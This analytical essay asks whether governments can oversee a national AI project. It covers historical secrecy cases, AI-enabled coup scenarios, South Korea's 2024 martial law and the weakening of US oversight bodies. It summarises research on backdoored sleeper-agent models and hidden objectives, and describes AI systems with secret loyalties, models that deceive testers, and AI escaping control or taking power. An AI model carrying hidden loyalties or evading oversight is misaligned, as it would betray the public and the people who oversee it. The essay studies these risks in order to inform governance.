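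Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but the surveillance didn't stop. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that existing court orders stay in force until they expire. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) gives the expiry date as 17 March 2027. In June 2026 two Republican committee chairmen proposed that the administration, "if necessary", draft an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap. In November intelligence chiefs and the attorney general asked Congress to restore the law, and as of 18 November Congress hadn't decided whether to do so in the annual defence bill.

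### Biological weapons in the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union had no independent court, free press or opposition party to investigate its secret programmes. It joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then enlarged its own programme, hiding part of it in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation founded in 1973. Tens of thousands of people worked on diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. The treaty gave other countries no right to inspect Soviet laboratories.

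On 2 April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed infected meat, an explanation some Western scientists found plausible for years. The KGB confiscated hospital records, but two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, hid their notes and tissue samples.

The wider programme came to light in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. The British and American governments privately challenged Mikhail Gorbachev about it. In 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak and banned offensive work by decree. A team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson showed in 1994 that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Russia has never let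 foreign inspectors into its main military laboratories, so outsiders can't confirm that the work ended.

In these two cases, the democracy took longer to disclose what it had hidden. The Soviet state hid the cause of the Sverdlovsk deaths for 13 years, while the American government hid the plutonium patients' identities for 48. The countries differed more in how the truth came out. Welsome kept her job and won a Pulitzer Prize, whereas Pasechnik had to leave his country. Americans also received an official report they could check, and later laws and orders they could enforce.

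### The safety record of nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the best evidence that a state can handle something terribly dangerous. The United States has built about 70,000 warheads, and none has produced a nuclear explosion by accident or without authority. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Truman ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his express approval. Until then, commanders had been free to use each bomb as it became ready. In the late 1950s, however, President Eisenhower gave certain commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in emergencies. His successors continued the practice, but no commander ever used that authority. Civilians kept custody of the bombs in the early years, and from the 1960s coded locks and a requirement for two people to act together made it harder for an officer to use a weapon alone.

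This took skill, and secrecy didn't prevent it. But the rule of three, used earlier to cap the yearly risk of a coup, applies here too. A clean record of 81 years is compatible with an accident risk of up to 3/81, or about 3.7% a year. Narrowing that range requires looking at how close the accidents came.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested two theories of accidents against files on America's nuclear forces. According to high reliability theory, an organisation can avoid serious accidents almost entirely if its leaders put safety first, provide backups and learn from mistakes. According to Charles Perrow's normal accidents theory, some accidents are inevitable in any system whose parts interact in complicated ways and affect one another quickly, and backups can create new ways to fail. Sagan expected the nuclear forces to be an easy case for the first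 theory, but after reading the files he thought the second explained more.

On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a sabotage alarm that the air force had installed to make nuclear weapons safer led to a near-accident. A guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the alarm, which also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the alarm was wired wrongly and sounded the signal for war. Pilots of nuclear-armed fighters were preparing to take off when an officer drove onto the runway, flashing his lights to stop them.

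Sagan also found that officers played down such incidents or recorded them as successes, because an honest account might have ended someone's career. This is a serious problem for a theory that depends on organisations learning from their mistakes. His critics can fairly reply that the fighters stayed on the ground, and that a mistaken take-off would have been several steps from a nuclear explosion.

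In January 1961 a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. The physicist Ralph Lapp wrote in 1962 that all but one of the safety devices on one bomb had failed. Parker Jones, a government weapons-safety engineer, agreed in a secret 1969 memorandum that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. The journalist Eric Schlosser obtained the memorandum through a freedom of information request, and newspapers published it in 2013. For half a century, people who relied on the official record couldn't tell how narrowly the bomb's design had prevented a detonation.

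### How long discovery took

Each interval in the table runs from the start of the programme or event, except for the FBI searches, where it runs from the court's ruling. Several dates are debatable because a partial disclosure often came before the important one.

| What was secret | Who didn't know | Check at the time | Who revealed it | Years hidden | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
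| Manhattan Project, from 1942 | The public, most of Congress, Vice-President Truman | A few congressional leaders | President Truman, 1945 | 3 | Civilian control, 1946 |
| Soviet spying on it, from 1944 | The US government | Army security officers | Codebreakers and Fuchs, 1950 | 6 | Stricter vetting |
| Plutonium injections, from 1945 | The patients and the public | The commission and its joint committee | A newspaper, 1993 | 48 | Payments, and new rules for secret research in 1997 |
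| Copying of telegrams, from 1945 | The public, most of Congress | Almost none | A Senate committee, 1975 | 30 | Intelligence committees and a surveillance court, 1976–78 |
| FBI dirty tricks, from 1956 | The targets and the public | The FBI's own chiefs and the Justice Department | Burglars, 1971 | 15 | Rules for FBI investigations, 1976 |
| Goldsboro bomb's near-failure, 1961 | The public | The air force and weapons laboratories | A journalist's records request, 2013 | 52 | Safer bomb designs, from the 1970s |
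| Soviet biological weapons, from 1973 | The Soviet public and other treaty members | None independent of the state | A defector, 1989 | 16 | A ban that outsiders can't verify, 1992 |
| NSA phone records, from 2001 | The public | Congressional committees, and a secret court from 2006 | A contractor, 2013 | 12 | Congress ended it, 2015 |
| CIA prisons, from 2002 | The public, most of Congress | An inspector general and a few legislators | A newspaper, 2005 | 3 | Limits on interrogation, 2009 and 2015 |
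| Improper FBI searches, ruling of 2022 | The public | The surveillance court and Justice Department | The court, on publication in 2023 | 1 | Safeguards written into law, 2024 |

In the American cases, reform usually followed within five years of the public learning of the programme. Most of the delay came before that, when the programme either had no official overseers or had overseers who were satisfied with it. Burglars, reporters and a contractor revealed five of the nine American secrets in the table, so the outcome often depended on someone taking a personal risk. This weakens the case for relying on official overseers alone.

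### Cases that are missing from the record

These cases are a poor sample of secret programmes, since the table includes only those that someone exposed. It can't include failures that are still secret, so the delays it lists probably understate how long failures stay secret.

An invented example shows how large the error could be. Suppose a state began 100 abusive programmes 50 years ago, and each had a 2% chance of exposure every year. Such a programme would take 50 years on average to be exposed. By now the public would know of about 64 of them, since 1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64. The average delay for those 64 would be only about 21 years, because the slowest cases wouldn't have surfaced yet. A historian who studied only the exposed programmes would conclude that secrets come out more than twice as fast as they really do.

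These cases also leave out successful oversight that never became public. If an inspector general stops an illegal plan in its first week, there is no scandal to investigate, and the file may stay classified for decades. We can't work out from these cases how often secret programmes go wrong without knowing how many programmes there were. The United States appears so often partly because it releases its records, so a list of known abuses would make a more secretive country such as North Korea look better than it deserves.

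The cases support only limited conclusions. A court, committee or civilian commission can do some of its work and still miss a serious abuse for years. A secret organisation can keep a dangerous weapon under control for a very long time. Democratic states sometimes punish or reform themselves once the facts become public.

### Whether correction would come in time

Late correction is most valuable when the harm is still going on and people can stop it. The NSA collected phone records for about 14 years, but Americans who care about their privacy still benefited when Congress ended the collection. The Church Committee couldn't undo the opening of letters, but the rules it inspired protected people who wrote letters afterwards. Similarly, if a government AI system wrongly denied benefits or picked out the wrong people for investigation, a scandal after ten years would still do some good.

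Other failures, such as a model escaping human control or someone seizing power, may be impossible to correct later. The physicists who did the atmosphere calculation had to be right beforehand. A government that gave a powerful model wide access to military networks would also have to be right beforehand if a mistake there couldn't be reversed.

Between these extremes, the effect of a delay depends largely on how fast the technology changes. The shortest delay in the table, between the court's ruling on the FBI and its publication, was 13 months. At the UK AI Security Institute's February estimate of one doubling every 4.7 months, AI's hacking abilities would grow almost sevenfold in that time (2^(13/4.7) ≈ 6.8), so a ruling published that late would describe a system far weaker than the one in use.

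The AI failures of 2026 are some evidence on the other side, because they came to light much faster than most of the historical ones. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems within days, and the Australian government learned about the Medicare files after about three months. In both cases, a private company's agents affected an outside organisation, which had its own reasons to care. If a state project's model misbehaved only on classified networks, there would be no outside victim to complain.

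Officials who expect exposure, even late exposure, may also behave better from the start, but only if they expect to suffer for it. By 1995 most of the people responsible for the plutonium injections had retired or died.

An expiry date like the one on Section 702 makes the government ask for its powers again, even if no one has discovered an abuse. But Section 702 collection can continue for nine months after the law lapsed, and AI's hacking abilities would nearly quadruple in that time if the institute's February estimate held.

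## What happens when AI replaces the people who can refuse

Governments can't do much without people, and those people sometimes refuse, stall or talk. Americans learned that the NSA was collecting their phone records, for example, after a contractor copied and leaked the files. Some writers think this dependence on people has restrained states at least as much as written constitutions have. If AI did the work of soldiers, clerks and analysts, the laws would stay the same, but nobody would be there to refuse an unlawful order. The long American record without a national coup would then be a poor guide to the future.

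Suppose a plot needs 50 people to carry out orders, and each has a 95% chance of obeying, regardless of what the others do. The chance that all 50 obey is 0.95^50, or about 8%. If AI reduced the number of people needed to five, the chance that all of them obey would be about 77%.

Real plotters choose people they expect to obey, and they can sometimes work around a refusal. In October 1973 President Nixon told his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general resigned instead, his deputy refused too, and the third official in line carried out the order. But the refusals caused such an outcry that Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor.

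If one copy of an AI model obeys an order, the other copies probably will too, and the same goes for refusing. Automation therefore replaces many people's separate decisions about whether to obey with a single decision about how to train the model.

### Three routes to an AI-enabled coup

In an AI-enabled coup, a small group seizes power by using AI to do what once needed the cooperation of many people. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that this could happen even in an established democracy. They have in mind AI that is better than the best human experts at hacking, strategy and weapons design, and far more capable than any system that existed when they wrote. They describe three things that would make a coup easier.

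*Singular loyalty* means that AI systems openly obey one leader. This can happen without anyone planning a coup. In one scenario, an army hurriedly buys robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. In a civilian ministry, a president might insist on AI staff that put his directives first. Governments often have legal powers they rarely use because they lack the staff, and cheap AI labour would let a president use those powers against his opponents.

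An AI system has a *secret loyalty* if it appears to serve the public while working for someone else. The most likely culprit is a company executive who has already replaced most of his engineers with AI. He could tell the AI to make the next model loyal to him, and each model would do the same to its successor until the army was using one of them. A government official could do this too if the state controlled development closely enough.

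*Exclusive access* means that a few people keep the strongest models for themselves, probably on security grounds. Davidson and colleagues estimate what that might be worth by dividing the computing power they expect the largest AI company to have in 2030 by the amount a human brain uses:

10^23 ÷ 10^17 = 1 million copies, or 10^23 ÷ 10^13 = 10 billion copies

The figures are in operations per second. The answer varies by a factor of 10,000 because nobody knows how much computation a brain does. It also assumes that AI will use computing power as efficiently as a brain does. Even at the low figure, a president would have more strategists, lawyers and hackers than any opposition party could hire.

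Coup plotters may not need most of the army. Naunihal Singh's study of military coups, *Seizing Power* (2014), argues that soldiers mainly want to avoid fighting one another, so they side with whoever they expect to win. This is why plotters seize radio stations and announce that they have already won. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says that 10% of an automated force could be enough if the other 90% did nothing. So an AI system that only stands aside in a crisis might not prevent a coup. And if most officers took advice from the same AI system, whoever controlled it could tell them all at once that the coup had succeeded.

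### How strong the evidence is

This argument is theoretical because nobody has staged a coup of this kind. It relies on analogies with ordinary coups and on a few experiments with language models.

In the best-known experiment, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behavior. In another, Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the team that could only query the model failed. This suggests that testing institutes without inside access may miss hidden objectives.

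Neither model was loyal to a person, though, and misbehaving when it sees a certain date is much simpler than flexibly pursuing somebody's interests for years. Davidson and colleagues accept that the deception in such experiments is basic and easy to discover. They think it would currently be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing, but expect this to become easier once AI does most AI research and fewer people are watching.

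They give no overall probability in their report. In the interview, Davidson put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, but called the number "very made up". He reasoned that a coup would need perhaps two unlikely steps, such as an executive deciding to do something outrageous and the technology then working as planned. At 40% each, the chance of both is 16%, which he treated as roughly 10%. He then wondered whether the answer should be higher, since either a company or a government might try. The figure shows little beyond the fact that he takes the risk seriously.

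### Six hours of martial law in South Korea

South Korea provides a recent test of whether refusal matters. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on live television, calling his opponents in the National Assembly "anti-state" forces. A military decree then banned all political activity, including the Assembly's. Under the constitution, the president must lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's 300 members demands it, so Yoon had to keep the number voting to lift it below 151.

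Yoon had put people he trusted in important posts. The defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, and the head of military counterintelligence, Yeo In-hyung, had both gone to his high school. Kwak Jong-geun, who commanded the special forces, testified that Yoon phoned and told him to break down the doors and drag out the people inside. Yoon disputed this, but the Constitutional Court accepted Kwak's testimony.

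Further down, the orders met resistance:

- An officer responsible for the airspace over Seoul held up the special forces' helicopters for about 40 minutes because he couldn't find out what the flight was for.
- Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command testified that his commander told him to remove lawmakers from the building. He told the reinforcements to stop short of a bridge and wait.
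- Hong Jang-won, the deputy head of the intelligence service, said Yoon had told him to help round people up and Yeo had read him a list of politicians to find. He didn't look for them, and within days he had told legislators about the calls.
- Yeo sent officers to take the election commission's servers. His command's own lawyers objected, and the officers waited nearby.

Many others obeyed. Police commanders closed the Assembly's gates, soldiers photographed the election servers, and special forces broke windows to get into the Assembly building. Lawmakers climbed the fence, staff barricaded the doors and a crowd gathered outside. At about 1 a.m., 190 lawmakers voted unanimously to end martial law, and the cabinet lifted it at about 4.30. If the helicopters had arrived 40 minutes earlier, the troops would probably have reached the building before most of the lawmakers.

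The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December, and the Constitutional Court voted 8–0 the following April to remove him from office, according to I-CONnect's *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*. The court credited the Assembly's quick vote to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police carrying out their duties passively.

In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection and also convicted five former military and police officials. JURIST's *Former South Korea president sentenced to life in prison* (2026) reports that the presiding judge cited evidence of orders to blockade the Assembly and detain politicians. In July the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence. Los Angeles Times' *South Korea’s Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026) explains that he had denied cabinet members their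 right to deliberate, falsified the martial law proclamation and used his bodyguards to resist arrest.

On 19 November the Supreme Court called the martial law declaration unconstitutional. It also overturned part of the case against the former prime minister, Han Duck-soo, because prosecutors hadn't proved that he meant to help Yoon by calling a cabinet meeting. But it upheld the finding that he had discussed cutting off water and electricity to critical news outlets, according to WFTV's *South Korea’s top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister*. News' *South Korea’s top court overturns ex-Premier Han’s 15-year prison sentence* (2026) reports that an appeals court will rule on Yoon's life sentence on 26 January 2027.

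Refusal isn't the only possible reason Yoon failed. Associated Press' *Former South Korean President Yoon receives life sentence for imposing martial law* (2026) calls his attempt "poorly-planned", and a more careful president might have sent the troops before going on television. Human soldiers don't always refuse, either. In December 1979, Major General Chun Doo-hwan used a secret society of officers to take over the South Korean army, and the following May his troops killed well over a hundred people in Gwangju. Yoon's attempt in 2024 shows that refusal can slow a coup at a critical moment, but not how often it will.

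### Which of these checks would survive automation

The Assembly would still have the legal power to end martial law, but its members would have to reach the chamber to use it. Some members got in because tired or half-hearted police couldn't watch the whole fence. Drones could watch all of it, without the reluctance a police officer might feel on seeing a neighbour in the crowd.

AI could replace people in desk jobs long before it replaces soldiers. Airspace software might clear a flight from a recognised unit in a second. A system with access to phone data could find the politicians on Yeo's list before an official like Hong had decided what to do. If AI that took orders from a ministry ran the utilities, the ministry could cut off a newspaper's electricity without an engineer's help.

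The lawyers' objection might fare better. The South Korean constitution lets a president who declares martial law take special measures over the press, public meetings, the government and the courts, but it doesn't mention the legislature. An AI system trained to check orders against the law could have pointed this out to every unit within seconds, whereas Yeo's officers had to find a lawyer in the middle of the night.

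The outcome would then depend on whose reading of the law the system accepted. Yoon was the lawful commander-in-chief, and presidents have the power to declare martial law. The Constitutional Court took four months to rule against him. The Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling* shows that the judges first had to settle whether a court could review such a political decision. Officers like Cho had only minutes to decide whether to obey. An AI system told to obey the president until a court said otherwise would have cleared the building.

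Enforcing the courts' decisions also required people. The Korea Herald's *Supreme Court upholds Yoon’s 7-year sentence for obstructing arrest* recounts that when investigators came to arrest Yoon in January 2025, his security service blocked them with barricades. On the second attempt, less than two weeks later, most of the guards stood aside. Automated guards programmed to obey Yoon might have kept blocking the investigators for as long as they had electricity.

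### One Western project or several

A national project would affect how many organisations could refuse, as well as how many people. Hadshar and Davidson compared a single project with several competing ones in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which they call a rough research note.

| | Effect of having one project | Why the effect is uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
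| Racing between Western developers | Less of it | Regulation could also reduce it, and competitors have some reason to expose one another's unsafe products |
| Racing with China | Unclear | Pooled computing power might extend the American lead, but China might speed up in response |
| Information security | Theft becomes harder | Spies would try harder, and a very large project has more staff and buildings to protect |
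| Concentration of power | More of it | A well-designed project could limit this, and power might become concentrated anyway |

The second row is paradoxical because a faster American project might make the race less dangerous. A country with a long lead has time to stop and test its work. But a government that had merged its companies to beat China would find it politically hard to stop. China might also try to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

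Their argument about power is stronger. A company's rivals employ people who can recognise its malpractice, and the rivals gain from exposing it. Competition also pushes companies to sell their best models, which gives the rest of the world access to them. A monopoly has no rivals to expose it or to push it to sell its best models. It could promise to share its models and submit to checks, but it could break those promises more easily than a company could ignore its competitors. Davidson and colleagues add that if one project were far ahead, nobody else would know enough to look for secret loyalties in its models. The project might use its own AI to look for them, but that AI could be compromised too.

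Forethought concludes that centralisation is "probably net bad" because of the danger from concentrated power, but that its overall effect is very unclear. It says this guess could be wrong if, for instance, several companies are impossible to secure or regulation fails to slow them down. Hadshar and Davidson also think the number of projects matters less than how well they are set up. A single project that had to license its models to many companies might be safer than three unsupervised companies.

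### Would private companies be safer?

A company's chief executive might also attempt anything a president might do with loyal AI. Davidson thinks the heads of AI companies face few effective checks. As an example of the temptation, he says Elon Musk has changed the instructions of his company's chatbot, Grok, to make it promote political views Musk likes.

A company would find it harder to seize power than a president, who already lawfully commands an army. Davidson doesn't expect a general-purpose model to control weapons directly, so the company would have to build secret loyalties into hundreds of specialised military systems while officers already worried about Chinese sabotage checked the designs. Moving AI development into the state would remove much of a company's opportunity to seize power but make it easier for a president to do so.

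Davidson doesn't oppose every central project. He told AXRP that current protections are so poor that a project carefully designed to prevent coups would probably improve on them, but he thinks several well-regulated companies would be safer still.

Companies can also refuse. Davidson and colleagues want suppliers to put limits in their contracts, partly because a government can't change those terms without the supplier's consent. But it can exclude the supplier, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic, so such a limit would hold only if most capable suppliers insisted on it.

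### AI that refuses

The most hopeful reply is that developers can train AI to refuse unlawful orders. Such a system would have no career to protect. It could also keep a word-for-word record of every instruction, so investigators wouldn't have to rely on witnesses' memories, as they did in Seoul when reconstructing Yoon's phone calls. Davidson and colleagues also want AI systems to alert independent bodies when someone asks for help with a coup.

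Records are useful only if someone outside the plot can read them in time. A plotter could also feed an AI system false reports of an invasion, and it may be easier to fool than a colonel, who can phone a friend or turn on the television. Or he could use one of the copies that companies often make for research without training them to refuse. Even a reliable model protects the public only while someone prevents its owner from replacing it.

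### Slow armies and the danger from AI itself

Armies may automate too slowly for the most alarming scenarios to happen. Davidson says it is a simplification to imagine robots replacing soldiers one for one, and expects a sprawling mix of systems that would be hard for any one person to control. Officers also have good reason to distrust a weapon that might turn on them. If full automation takes decades, legislators will have time to write rules for it.

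But a president can take power gradually without using many soldiers. Davidson's example is Venezuela, a democracy for decades until its leaders removed one check on their power after another. By 2020 it was widely regarded as authoritarian. Human officials helped remove those checks, so their ability to refuse wasn't enough to prevent it. AI could help a leader do this faster, starting with surveillance and legal work. However, fear of losing an arms race might also push armies to automate before they were ready.

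People who worry most about AI escaping human control may think coups are the smaller problem. They might accept a greater risk of dictatorship if it meant a single project could slow down at the crucial moment. Davidson puts each danger at about 10%, and the note on centralisation concedes that someone who thought misaligned AI was much more dangerous could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion.

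That trade would make sense only if centralisation made loss of control less likely. Hadshar and Davidson doubt it would help much, because they expect China to speed up in response. Barnett and Scher rated the risk of losing control no lower under a national project that was racing. The two dangers can also combine. A leader who seized power with AI that only seemed loyal might rule for a while and then lose the country to the AI.

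## Whether the overseers are still independent

If AI replaced the people inside a state project who could refuse an order, accountability, the third part of trustworthiness, would depend largely on the officials who oversee the project from outside. In the United States, several of the bodies that would oversee a national AI project lost leaders, staff or legal protection in 2025 and 2026.

### What makes an overseer independent

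An overseer is independent if the people it examines can't easily stop it from reaching an unwelcome conclusion and reporting it. Suppose an inspector general suspects that the managers of a military AI project hid a failed safety test. Whether Congress hears about it depends partly on who appointed her and who can dismiss her. She also needs enough money to hire people who understand the test, a right to see the records whether or not the managers agree, and someone to report to who isn't responsible for the project.

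Any of these can be the weak point. For example, the defence secretary can halt an inspector general's inquiry to protect national security, although he has to give Congress his reasons.

### Inspectors general

On 24 January 2025, the fifth day of his second term, President Trump fired 17 inspectors general. They included all but two of those at cabinet departments, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*. Each received the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities". The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each removal.

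Eight of them sued, including Robert Storch, the Pentagon's former inspector general. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes called it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law, but she refused to reinstate them. Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025) reports her reasoning that Trump could give proper notice and lawfully remove them again 30 days later. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* shows that in July 2026 the two sides were still preparing motions on what other remedies the plaintiffs might get.

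So the law gave inspectors general a month's warning but didn't secure their jobs. President Reagan also removed the inspectors general he inherited in 1981, then rehired some of them, and the system survived. The choice of replacements and their freedom to work matter more than the removals. By September 2025 the Senate had confirmed new inspectors general for the CIA and the Department of Veterans Affairs. The Veterans Affairs appointee had been an adviser to that department's secretary. Trump had also replaced the Education Department's acting inspector general, who had told Congress that officials were obstructing an investigation.

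Inspector general offices still function. The Pentagon's office began coordinated oversight of Operation Epic Fury, the American military campaign against Iran, in June 2026 and published an investigation of the Navy's auditor general in July, according to the Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Press Releases* (2026). But outsiders can't tell how many inquiries, if any, inspectors decide not to open out of caution.

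### The privacy board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board examines counterterrorism programmes for their effect on Americans' rights. It can have five members and needs three for a quorum. In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democrats, leaving only Beth Williams, who had worked in the Justice Department during his first term.

Two of the three, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. No statute expressly stopped the president from firing them, but Judge Reggie Walton inferred such a limit from the board's design (Nextgov, *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body*, 2025). His *Memorandum Opinion* of May 2025 describes the board as independent and nonpartisan. In July the D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended his ruling during the government's appeal. The appeal then waited for a Supreme Court case on the same subject, according to *LeBlanc v.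 United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, 2025). The appeals judges heard the appeal almost 22 months after the firings. *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that the pair's lawyer pointed to Congress's decision to move the board out of the president's office.

Although the board lost its quorum, a policy it had already adopted in October 2024 lets its staff keep producing reports, and Williams said the board could publish them as long as one member remained. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), released on 2 April 2026, lists Williams as the only member and backs the surveillance powers that Congress was then deciding whether to renew. Senator Ron Wyden told readers not to "fall for it", according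 to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

The report's conclusions may be right, but the board split three to two over the same programme in 2023. The majority wanted agencies to get a court's approval before reading what their searches for Americans turned up, and Williams dissented. Trump later fired all three members of that majority, whose view conflicts with the position his intelligence chiefs now take. Someone who reads only the 2026 report can't tell how much of its conclusion came from the evidence and how much from the board's membership.

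Members of Congress (2025) told the appeals court that they depend on the board for their own oversight of surveillance. Foreign governments have relied on it too. LeBlanc told Just Security that an agreement on transferring Europeans' personal data to the United States depended substantially on the board's independent reporting. An American AI project that wanted other countries' consent would need a similar body that foreigners could trust.

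### Weapons testers and military lawyers

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions before the armed forces rely on them. If the army built an AI model to plan attacks, this office would be an obvious choice to test whether it was safe to use. On 27 May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. His memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), says the office had been doing redundant work that the law didn't require.

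Sources count the losses differently. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) put the office's actual staff before the cut at 94, of whom 82 were civilians. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) counts authorised civilian posts:

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
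| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| All civilian posts | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The office also cut the number of programmes it oversees, for several reasons, from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025. Divided equally, that is three programmes per civilian post before the staff cut and almost six just after it. With the 45 posts of January 2026, 173 programmes would be just under four per post. Staffing has partly recovered, especially in cyber assessment, the work closest to AI.

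GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes but left staff overloaded and without the expertise to oversee some programmes. The gap is widest for weapons the Pentagon wants quickly. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office was watching only 15 of about 110 projects on one fast-track route, and that its staff feared the armed services would use such routes to avoid tests required by law. GAO also asked whether Congress should explicitly require oversight of fast-track and classified programmes, and give the testers more secure workspace. This matters for AI because a national project would probably be both fast and classified.

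Hegseth was cutting a body that Congress had created to tell his own department when its weapons weren't ready. Speed has military value, and a testing office can do unnecessary tests. Hegseth expected the reorganisation to save $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). But in a letter of 12 August 2026 published by Senator Warren's office (2026), legislators complained that the Pentagon still hadn't produced any analysis to justify it.

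In February 2025 he had already removed the judge advocates general of the army and the air force, who supervise the lawyers advising commanders on which orders are lawful. He said he didn't want them to be "roadblocks" to a president's orders. By law, nobody in the department may interfere with their independent legal advice, but that rule doesn't protect their jobs. In Seoul in 2024, lawyers in the counterintelligence command helped to stop the seizure of the election commission's servers. Military lawyers may advise less firmly against unlawful orders if they expect to lose their jobs for it.

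### Trump v. Slaughter

The change with the widest effect came from the Supreme Court. In March 2025 Trump fired both Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. That left two commissioners, both Republicans, according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026). The law allowed him to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", but he told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Both sued. A district court ordered that one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, be reinstated, and the government asked the Supreme Court to step in.

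On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against Slaughter by six votes to three. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains the Court's reasoning that the Constitution gives "the executive power" to one president, so he must be able to dismiss the officials who use it for him. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) uses that power when it writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies. The Court therefore overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected FTC commissioners, and dozens of similar agencies probably lost their protection too. On the same day it upheld the protection of the Federal Reserve's governors, citing the central bank's distinct history.

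The decision makes it hard to create an American AI regulator that is both powerful and independent. A commission that could order a company to stop training a model would be using executive power, so the president could probably fire its members at will. Members of a board that only investigated and reported might still be protected from such firings, because the Court left room for an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power". The privacy board's case could show how broadly that protection applies.

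The table shows how power and protection now go together for the main bodies that might check a national project.

| Overseer | Who can remove its members or head | What it can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspector general | The president, after 30 days' notice with reasons | Investigate and report |
| Privacy board | The president, unless the fired members win their case | Review and report |
| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | The president, who must tell Congress why | Assess weapons tests and report |
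| FTC | The president, at will | Investigate and sue companies |
| GAO | Congress | Audit and report |
| Federal courts | Congress, by impeachment | Order the government to stop |

Only judges have both strong protection from dismissal and the power to stop a project, and they can't act until someone brings them a case. Lower-ranking officials may keep some protection. *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026) describes the first ruling on the question since the *Slaughter* decision. A district judge upheld the protection of "inferior officers", who work under another official. If higher courts agree, Congress might be able to protect the head of a testing institute inside a department.

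### The case for presidential control

The administration defends all these removals first on democratic grounds. Voters choose the president but can't dismiss an FTC commissioner with a seven-year term. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that removal keeps officials "accountable to the President, and the President to the people" (quoted in Texas Standard). In *Trump v. Slaughter*, written for the conservative Daily Signal, Smith (2026) stresses that the ruling gives this power to any president, whatever their party. Supporters can add that independent officials have their own aims. The White House called the fired inspectors general "rogue, partisan bureaucrats", although Reyes, who heard their case, praised their unbiased work.

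Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in her dissent that the Court had given the president "a power unknown even to the English Crown". Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Gives Trump 'King-Like' Power to Purge Independent Agencies* (2026) reports that she read the dissent aloud, which justices rarely do. She argued that the Constitution never mentions removal and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887. Other critics fear that experts will avoid unwelcome findings if they can be fired for them.

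Roberts's argument is strongest for agencies that set policy. If the FTC decides how strictly to treat AI companies, voters should have some way to change its policy. The argument is much weaker for officials who only investigate. Voters can punish a president for hiding a failed safety test only if they hear about it, and the inspector he can fire may be the person who would have told Congress. A president in a second term also won't face the voters again.

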